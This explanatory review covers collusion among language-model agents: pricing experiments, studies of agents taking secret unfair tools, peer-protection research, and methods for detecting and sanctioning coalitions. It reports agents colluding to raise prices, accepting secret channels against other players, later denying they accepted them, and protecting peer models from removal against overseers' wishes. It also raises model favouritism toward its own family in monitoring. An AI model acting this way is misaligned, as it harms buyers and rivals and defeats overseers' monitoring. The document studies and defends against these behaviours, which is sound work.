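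Matching prices alone don't show that. Sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price when they compete as hard as they can. If the wholesale price is 10 and everyone charges 10.01, buyers have nothing to complain about, but if everyone charges 15, they do. Copies of one model might also work out the same price separately, without reacting to one another at all. Anthropic itself presents the pricing games as an example of what happens when agents all act alike. The three explanations lead to different expectations:

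| | Hard competition | Copies making the same calculation | Threat of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price level | Near cost | Could be anywhere | Above cost |
| One seller cuts its price | Others follow, if they can cover their costs | Others carry on as before | Others cut theirs too, and may later return to the old price |
| Sellers can't see rivals' prices | Stays near cost | Prices still match | Prices fall or drift apart |

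Anthropic's account of the game without a channel describes only the matching, which is consistent with all three columns. Researchers usually look at the price level first. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues, who tested whether pricing agents built on language models reach prices above the competitive level without being designed to collude. This test measures the harm to buyers, but the behavior in either the second or the third column could produce high prices.

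Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues define tacit collusion in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* as sellers' ability to coordinate on higher prices or profits, at consumers' expense, without an explicit agreement. The legal treatment of collusion, they note, depends on whether it is explicit, tacit or a mixture, but buyers pay the same either way. A regulator that looked only for incriminating messages would find many in Anthropic's first game and none in the second.

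### What one sentence in the prompt can do

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Collusion weakened when the agents differed. This fits the repeated-game account, in which a seller that cares less about the future has less to fear from a price war.

Simply telling the agents in their prompt to avoid collusion, without explaining how, worked even better. Prices fell to about $1.03 to $1.05, close to the sellers' cost and below what each agent would have charged to maximize its own profit if they had competed only once. The agents had stopped colluding, but they had also given up profit that a competitor that wasn't colluding would have kept.

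Instructions can also strengthen collusion. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents played a market game, and a language model then revised their general instructions based on the results. After repeated revisions, the agents colluded more stably. An owner could therefore end up with a colluding agent without having written the instruction that caused the collusion. An owner who notices may be reluctant to prohibit it, because doing so would reduce their profits.

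### Accepting a tool described as unfair

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would accept the means to collude when the offer itself described them as secret and unfair to the other players. Each trial went like this:

1. One of four agents in a game receives an offer of either a private message channel or secret strategic hints. It may refuse without penalty.
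2. If it accepts, it chooses a partner.
3. The partner receives an invitation, which it may also refuse. The tool works only if both accept.

The experiments used two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and the next player may challenge the claim. Two partners can protect each other by never challenging each other's claims. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and a player can freeze a neighbour for five steps.

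Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged in its explanation that the tool was unfair, then accepted it for the strategic benefit.

Zeng and Rudzicz then reworded the offer without changing the tool. The table gives acceptance rates for the private channel:

| Wording of the offer | Mistral-7B | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
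|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair (the original) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral: private, with no mention of unfairness or opponents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Doesn't say that the game's designer offers it | 100% | 52% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Leaves out only the label "unfair" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Raises ethical concerns | 81% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Raises ethical concerns and warns of penalties | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

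Raising ethical concerns reduced acceptance most. Across both tools, the larger models' acceptance rates fell to between 0% and 16%, but three of the small models still accepted more than half the time. Neutral wording increased acceptance, and both models that had refused began to accept. The effect of neutral wording is more worrying, because someone who wants two agents to collude has no reason to call the tool unfair or raise ethical concerns.

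The third row suggests that some models treated the designer's offer as permission. The effect was larger for Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted the channel every time the designer offered it and never when the offer didn't mention the designer. Taking an advantage offered by whoever sets the rules is not obviously cheating, so the acceptance rates probably overstate how readily these models would join a conspiracy their principals had forbidden.

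Refusals are also hard to interpret. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered useful tools open to every player on equal terms, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them all, so it had apparently refused other tools because they were unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools too.

A single model that refuses to collude can still protect a whole group. When GPT-4.1 accepted an offer of hints, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude turned down every invitation. As a result, only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers of hints led to a working alliance. A group in which every model accepts would lack this protection.

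Four small models continued the games using the tools. In Liar's Bar, partners with a private channel challenged 31% of claims, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. They promised not to challenge each other in nearly three-quarters of their messages. In Cleanup, the players outside the alliance almost stopped earning.

Zeng and Rudzicz also tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. All four accepted every neutrally worded offer of the channel. When the offer called the channel unfair, the two GPT models accepted it 10% and 6% of the time, Sonnet 5 never did, and Opus 5 always did. Opus 5's acceptance rate fell to 20% when the prompt added that an evaluator could inspect its decision. It also fell, to 64%, when the prompt said that an evaluator could not inspect it, so mentioning an evaluator had some effect by itself.

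Agents' later reports were unreliable. In 72 of 456 follow-ups, an agent denied having accepted the tool, and in 65 of those it kept the tool. Almost all the denials came when the observer could see only the agent's report, not the record. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting fair tools, so its denials may have had little to do with collusion.

### Protecting other models

Agents may also side with one another when no score depends on it. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a team led by Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song found that leading models sometimes acted to keep another model from being removed, against their overseers' wishes.

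Song told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting peers, which rules out a direct order but leaves other explanations. A model might care what happens to the other model. It might equally object to deleting anything useful, or be repeating a familiar plot from fiction. Replacing the other model with a valuable database could help narrow this down. If the models protected the database just as often, loyalty would not be needed to explain the result.

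*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another for its own sake. Its tests measure only apparent regard, meaning behaviour that fits the definition whatever its cause. In one test, an agent had just enough computing time to finish its jobs before a deadline. A second agent then arrived that could make no progress unless the first gave up places in the queue. In another test, an agent managed a subordinate whose work had received abusive comments.

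Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard on average across seven settings and GPT-5.5 the least, but the ranking varied by setting. Grok 4.3 gave up its place in a queue most readily, yet almost never comforted a subordinate. Claude, Gemini and GPT together comforted subordinates in 43% of cases but supported peers in only 14%, perhaps because a manager has some responsibility for its staff.

Claude and Gemini each treated agents from their own model family better than agents from other families, while Grok treated other Grok agents worse. Averaged over the settings, the difference reached 13 percentage points.

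This could matter for safety because developers often have one model check another's work, and a checker that wanted to spare the other model from correction or shutdown might hide what it found. But Cassel and colleagues say nobody has yet established a link between regard for another model's welfare and this kind of collusion in current models, and that it is unclear whether such regard drove the cooperation in the July attack.

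### A standard for withstanding coalitions

A designer may not need to know why agents collude if the group's rules leave them nothing to gain by it. The usual test of stability in game theory, the Nash equilibrium, requires only that no player could gain by changing its behaviour alone. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern developed a stricter standard, the (*k*, *t*)-robust equilibrium, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006).

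The first number, *k*, is how many self-interested players can coordinate without being able to gain from it. The second, *t*, is how many faulty players can behave in any way without affecting the other players' payoffs. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) states the combined requirement that *k* players must be unable to gain by coordinating, even if the *t* faulty players join them. A Nash equilibrium guarantees only *k* = 1 and *t* = 0.

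Suppose three sellers compete once, each charging its cost of 10 and holding enough stock for every buyer. If two of them raise their prices, the third gets all the customers and the two gain nothing, so the arrangement withstands *k* = 2 colluding sellers. It also withstands *t* = 1 faulty seller, because the honest sellers still earn zero whatever the faulty one charges. But it doesn't withstand both at once, because if the faulty seller charges 15, the other two can charge 14.99 and share the profit. With *n* sellers, *k* + *t* can be at most *n* − 1.

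Limited stock weakens this protection. If each of three sellers can serve only half the buyers, two that raise their prices still get the customers the third can't supply. The arrangement then withstands only a seller acting alone (*k* = 1).

The same test applies to a cartel. With three patient sellers, no single member gains by leaving, so the cartel passes for *k* = 1 and *t* = 0. It fails for *t* = 1, because one faulty seller that always charges 10 takes every customer and leaves the others with nothing. The test counts only the players' payoffs, so passing it doesn't show whether an arrangement is good for buyers.

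*Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* assumes that coalition members know who is self-interested, faulty or honest, while honest players know only the maximum number of self-interested players, *k*, and of faulty players, *t*. Honest players can still deter a coalition if *t* + 1 players are able to punish it, so retaliation can protect a group as well as hold a cartel together. However, the designer has to choose *k* in advance, which is difficult when agents are copies of one another. If all three sellers are copies that would decide to raise prices at the same moment, the designer should assume *k* = 3, and charging cost is not stable against a coalition of that size.

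### Loyalty, obedience, training or incentive

Incentives explain the pricing games well. The sellers earned more by colluding, and collusion weakened when the agents differed from one another. But incentives can't explain why a one-sentence instruction against collusion pushed prices below what a selfish seller would charge, because the instruction didn't change the payoffs. The agents in that experiment seem to have followed it even though they earned less.

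These two explanations are hard to separate in a language model, which has no use for money and pursues profit because it is prompted to. Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points but kept the rules and the scoring. Acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 100% to 14% for GPT-4.1 and to 24% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 still accepted the private channel every time, and the seven open-weight models that had accepted both tools continued to accept both. Those seven models may have inferred the goal from the scoring alone, or they may accept most things they are offered.

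According to *New Research Reveals AI Models Refuse to Kill Each Other*, Song's team favours the explanation that models protect their peers because they pick up human concerns with survival and social loyalty from their training data. This is plausible but difficult to test, since all these models learned from human writing. Human writing is also full of betrayal, so the same explanation could cover a model that turned its peers in. The explanation also doesn't rule out loyalty in the models, since people learn loyalty from others too, and where a disposition came from doesn't settle what it now aims at.

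The evidence for loyalty itself is weak. The best evidence is that Claude and Gemini prefer their own families, but Cassel and colleagues offer two other explanations. The family name may work as a group label, as the meaningless labels did in Lee's simulations, or a model may have better grounds to trust another that reasons as it does. Claude Opus 4.8 also helped more when it had to give up less to do so, but a generous agent might do this as well as a calculating one. Grok's harsher treatment of other Groks is evidence against a general rule that models side with their own kind.

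If Claude goes easier on Claude than on other models, a company has grounds to choose a different model to monitor Claude, even without knowing what causes the preference.

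## Detecting and limiting harmful coalitions

If three hauliers' bots all quote £120 for the same delivery every morning, the warehouse operator can't tell from the quotes whether the bots are colluding or are copies of the same bot that made the same calculation. Coordination can also look like competition, because bots that take turns winning quote different prices.

### Looking inside the agents

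Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, look for coalitions in the agents' hidden states, the numbers that a neural network calculates between its input and its output. They expect the hidden states of coalition members to carry information about one another, perhaps before anything changes in the agents' behaviour. Their method has four steps:

1. Record every agent's hidden states in many situations.
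2. For each pair of agents, estimate the mutual information, which is how much knowing one agent's state reduces uncertainty about the other's.
3. Draw a graph with a link between every two agents, weighted by their mutual information.
4. Split the graph in two where the links between the parts are weak compared with the links inside them.

If *H* measures uncertainty in bits, the mutual information of states *X* and *Y* is

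*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*, *Y*)

Suppose each agent's state is high half the time and low half the time. The mutual information between two agents is 0 bits if their states are independent, about 0.53 bits if they match 90% of the time, and 1 bit if they always match.

In step 4, cutting the links with the smallest total weight would often separate only one poorly connected agent. Berg and colleagues therefore use a normalised cut, which divides the total weight of the cut links by the total link weight of the agents on each side, then adds the two results. Suppose bots A and B share 0.5 bits, C and D share 0.5, and every other pair shares 0.1. Each bot's links then add up to 0.7.

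| Split | Weight cut | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, D | 0.4 | 0.4/1.4 + 0.4/1.4 = 0.57 |
| A and B, C, D | 0.7 | 0.7/0.7 + 0.7/2.1 = 1.33 |
| A, C and B, D | 1.2 | 1.2/1.4 + 1.2/1.4 = 1.71 |

Twelve agents allow 2,047 splits, and the number doubles with each further agent. Spectral partitioning finds a good split without checking them all. If *M* is the table of mutual information and *D* has each agent's total link weight on its diagonal, the method calculates

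*L* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *M* *D*^(−1/2)

where *I* is here the identity matrix. It then takes the eigenvector of *L* with the second-smallest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and this one has a number for each agent. Agents with positive numbers go on one side and those with negative numbers on the other. For the four bots, the list is (½, ½, −½, −½), which gives the best split in the table.

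The calculation returns a split even when there is no coalition, so Berg and colleagues divide the average mutual information within the parts by the average between them. In the example, this ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5. A ratio near 1 means the split is probably meaningless. If the ratio is well above 1, they can split each part again to look for smaller coalitions.

The first test of the method used twelve small networks that learned by trial and error. The networks formed three groups of four, each made up of two pairs, and earned rewards for choosing the same action as their group and their partner. The method separated the groups cleanly in four of five runs and found all six pairs in every run. When two agents swapped groups halfway through training, rewards soon returned to normal, but the method's grouping changed to match the new groups.

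Berg and colleagues ran a control experiment with agents that merely act alike. Twelve agents learned separately to imitate one of three fixed rules, and those with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time. Grouping the agents by behaviour produced three coalitions, although none of the agents had interacted. When the researchers gave each agent its own random inputs and examined the hidden states, the ratio was 1.01, so the method correctly found no coalition.

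The control is weaker evidence than it seems because its agents exchanged no messages and received independent inputs. Each agent's hidden state depended only on its own network and input, so the states had to be independent, whatever the agents had learned. Agents that had learned to collude would also have passed this test. In the successful experiment, all members of a group received the same target as part of their input. When Berg and colleagues gave the control agents shared inputs, false groups appeared in their hidden states too. Shared inputs may therefore explain much of the method's success. To use the method on three bots that all read the same delivery order, an investigator would first have to estimate how much of their similarity comes from the order, perhaps by running each bot alone.

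In the second test, Berg and colleagues gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, prompts about four people and analysed its hidden states at the four names. When the prompts described two teams, the split matched the teams in all five runs, even when only the people's interactions revealed who worked together. But when the prompts named teams that contradicted those interactions, the split matched the named teams. The ratio was also only about 1.09 for the basic two-team prompts. These results suggest that the method can find how a model represents a described group, but the test involved no interacting agents, so it doesn't show that the method can find a coalition among several running models.

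Berg and colleagues recommend the method for deciding what to investigate further, and say it can't establish collusion or intent by itself. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that detectors reading internal states mostly register that an agent was told to collude, not that it decided to. To use these detectors, the warehouse operator would also need access to every bot's internal states, which a haulier that rents its model from another company may be unable to provide.

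### Screening prices and ratings

Outcome screens need only records of what the agents did. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how regulators screen electricity markets for prices that bunch together and for producers that withhold capacity at the same time. In public tenders, they look for unusual distributions of bids and for firms that win in rotation. A suspicious pattern leads to an investigation into its cause.

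The operator could screen ratings in a similar way. If five agents approve 98% of one another's jobs, while everyone else approves 80% of the same agents' jobs, the five may be colluding. The gap could also arise because they give one another easier jobs.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops an audit that does not require knowing whether sellers communicated. It uses a seller's own data to estimate calibrated regret, which is roughly how much more the seller would have earned if it had charged a better price each time it used a given one. Suppose two sellers with a unit cost of £10 both charge £15 and split 100 buyers equally, so each makes a profit of £250. If one had charged £14 while the other stayed at £15, it could have sold to all 100 buyers and made £400, so its regret is £150. A seller that keeps passing up such gains fails the audit, whether it is honouring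 an agreement or is a copy of its rival that reasoned the same way. This protects buyers in both cases, but an honest seller with bad pricing software could also fail.

Other tests measure how sellers respond to one another. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) forces one pricing program to cut its price for a single period, to see whether the rival retaliates before prices recover. The programs in its experiment had learned to lower prices but apparently not to raise them again, so their high prices were weak evidence of a deliberate strategy.

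Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, note that a price record contains only the situations that occurred, and propose that an auditor query copies of the sellers' pricing programs that have stopped learning. With two sellers and three possible prices, there are nine combinations of last period's prices. The auditor asks what the programs would charge after each one and draws an arrow to the resulting combination. In their competitive example, all nine arrows lead to both sellers charging the low price. In their collusive examples, seven combinations lead to the low price before the sellers return to the higher one, and this period of low prices is the punishment for undercutting.

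The auditor doesn't need to know costs or demand. Across 1,800 pairs of trained programs, three measures of such detours had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with a profit-based index of collusion. The measures miss sellers that punish a price cut forever, because their prices never return to the higher level. They would also be hard to apply to language models, because a model's next price can depend on any text it has read, and an auditor couldn't list all the situations.

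| Method | What the investigator needs | If copies reach a high price independently |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Access to every agent's internals | May flag them because they share inputs |
| Price screen | Public prices | Probably flags them |
| Regret audit | One seller's data | Flags them if undercutting would have paid |
| Forced price cut | Control of one seller's price | Clears them if the others don't react |
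| Strategy graph | Pricing programs that have stopped learning | Clears them if there is no punishment |

Sellers may be colluding even when their prices don't match. According to *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), they can collude through the settings of their learning programs, and the resulting prices may differ statistically.

### Written rules and enforced sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (*Institutional AI*, 2026) tested whether rules could stop collusion in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, chose how much of two products to make. They couldn't send messages, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits. In the standard set-up, one firm made product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. The study replicates earlier work in which each product's price is 100 − *Q*/2, where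 *Q* is the total quantity.

With those figures, competing firms would each make about 47 units of the product they can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products would sell for about $63, and each firm would earn about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead made 60 units of its cheaper-to-make product and left the other to its rival, prices would rise to $70 and each firm's profit to $1,800. This is market division, and the firms can arrive at it just by watching each other's output.

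Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. One had no governance. In another, the prompt forbade collusion, market division and restricting output, but nothing enforced the rules. The third had a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm could be in and the permitted moves between them:

Active → Warning → Fined → Suspended

Every round, software checked firms' output and market shares against fixed thresholds. A firm that continued to specialise after a warning could lose 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for a round, and persistent offenders could be suspended from the market for several rounds. Warnings and suspensions expired, and firms could earn credits towards lower fines by diversifying. The software could take only the actions on the public list, and it logged each one.

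Sanctions deter a profit-seeking firm if the probability of a sanction, *p*, multiplied by its cost, *S*, is at least the gain from colluding:

*p* × *S* ≥ gain

In the example, a firm gains about $356 a round from dividing the market. If the software detects this half the time, the sanction must cost the firm at least $711 to offset the gain.

The study used three models, each paired with itself and with each of the others. Each of these six configurations had 15 runs per condition, or 90 runs per condition in total. Collusion tiers ran from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), depending on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive level:

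| | No governance | Written rules | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialisation, more specialised firm | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |

Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The governance graph had large advantages over no governance, with *d* values of 1.28 for mean tier, 1.05 for concentration and 1.51 for specialisation. Its advantages over written rules were also large, at 1.21, 0.92 and 1.50 respectively.

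Written rules had no reliable effect. They reduced the mean tier for pairs of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. One sentence against collusion worked very well in the pricing experiment described earlier, so written rules can help, but operators shouldn't depend on them.

The governance graph reduced collusion in all six configurations. A test that treats each configuration as one observation gives *p* = 0.031, the smallest value possible with six observations. But the threat of sanctions was rarely enough by itself. The software took at least one enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total.

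The software also based its sanctions partly on concentration and specialisation, the study's main outcomes, and it sent firms notices advising them to diversify. The results therefore show that firms followed much of the advice, but not how far buyers benefited. Total profits fell by 16%, partly because of the fines. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the advice.

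*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that research of this kind often relies on two-agent markets with fixed protocols. Adding agents can change the result.

### Why a small test can mislead

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses a naming game to study the effects of group size. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings and doesn't know the group's size. All the agents in a group use the same model.

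Most groups eventually settled on one word, and larger groups did so more predictably. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose with size:

| Agents | Groups settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance choices can fill every agent's memory and decide the outcome in a group of three, but in a group of 1,000 chance choices mostly cancel out, so the result depends on how the model tends to react to recent meetings. Testing a single agent with an empty memory doesn't reveal this tendency. When choosing between "straight" and "gay", individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more came to favour "gay", so testing only groups of five or fewer would have missed the reversal.

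The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so no single test size is enough. Running 10,000 language models would be expensive, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for all 1,365 possible memories, then simulated large groups from those probabilities. Direct runs with the models closely matched the simulations.

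The naming game rewards agreement and has no victim, so it doesn't test collusion. In a summary by Quadir for City St George's, University of London, Flint says there is no reason to think collusion is immune to size effects. Pricing experiments support him, although in them adding agents can reduce collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, three sellers colluded more slowly than two but could reach higher prices. With four sellers, prices were 11% above the competitive level, and with five only 3%, with no lasting collusion during the experiment. But in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms of unequal size, all using GPT-4, kept average prices 12% to 32% above the competitive level. An operator that expects 50 bots should therefore test several group sizes, including small ones, in its own kind of market.

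### Limiting collusion without stopping teamwork

Most agents that work closely together are not colluding, so even an accurate screen mostly flags honest ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pairs of agents collude, and a screen catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest pairs. It flags about 59 pairs, of which about 50 are honest. Suspending every flagged pair would stop far more honest teamwork than collusion. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh sanctions can also make agents avoid useful cooperation. A mild first response, such as a warning or a review, limits both problems.

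Evidence is mixed on whether using different models, a popular precaution, reduces collusion. In the study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs of different models averaged a collusion tier of 3.22 without governance, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tested models from four companies in markets with four sellers. Only the market with one seller per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Which models took part mattered more than how many different models there were. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep any market from settling, while mixtures of the other three models settled as reliably as single-model markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pairing a language model with an older kind of learning program prevented lasting collusion.

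A single flaw is less likely to affect every agent in a team that mixes models. However, the team may have to use a weaker model for some jobs and do more work to make its agents' messages and files compatible. For a team with one owner and no rivals, the benefit may not justify these drawbacks.

Limiting communication makes explicit agreements harder. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission had container shipping companies stop announcing possible future price rises, because the announcements could signal the companies' intentions to one another. They also cite advice to use sealed bids, which let a cartel member undercut the others without being detected immediately. But firms in the governance study divided markets without exchanging a message, and Anthropic's sellers matched prices they could see on a public board. Hiding prices from rivals would go further, but it would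 also make offers harder for buyers to compare.

Honest teams lose useful information under these limits. In the hidden-profile problems, groups failed because members didn't share or press facts that only they knew, and a narrow channel would make this worse. If a message can contain only a dock number and a time, an agent can't explain that a lorry has broken down in front of dock 4.

Sanctions also need identities that last. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer can copy an agent or alter it slightly at almost no cost, and nobody has settled when the result counts as a new agent. Attaching penalties to the owner would avoid this question, because the haulier would still owe a fine after switching bots. But the haulier might then be fined for behaviour it neither programmed nor foresaw. Registration, like an entry fee, is also hardest on small firms and on agents started for a single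 job.

Regulators can get evidence from a cartel's own members by rewarding those who report it. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose similar immunity for the first agent to report a collusive arrangement.

Immunity may not be enough to make a colluding agent report its partner. Suppose two agents each expect another £100 from colluding, and an agent loses £500 if only its partner reports. An agent that expects its partner to stay silent gets £100 by staying silent too, but nothing by reporting with immunity. Reporting is better only if the agent thinks its partner might report. A reward of more than £100 would make reporting better even if the partner stayed silent, but it would also give agents a reason to accuse honest colleagues, and colleagues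 who expect accusations may share less. Requiring evidence, such as signed messages, would reduce false reports, but it would also exclude witnesses that have only seen suspicious behaviour.

How much it is worth monitoring and restricting agents' coordination depends on who would lose from it. Alder's scheduler and forklift serve the same owner, so restricting their messages would mostly slow them down. If the operator auctions the docks, it has good reason to stop Alder's and Birch's schedulers from discussing bids. It could still let both report breakdowns and late lorries to the gate controller, which would pass the reports on to everyone.
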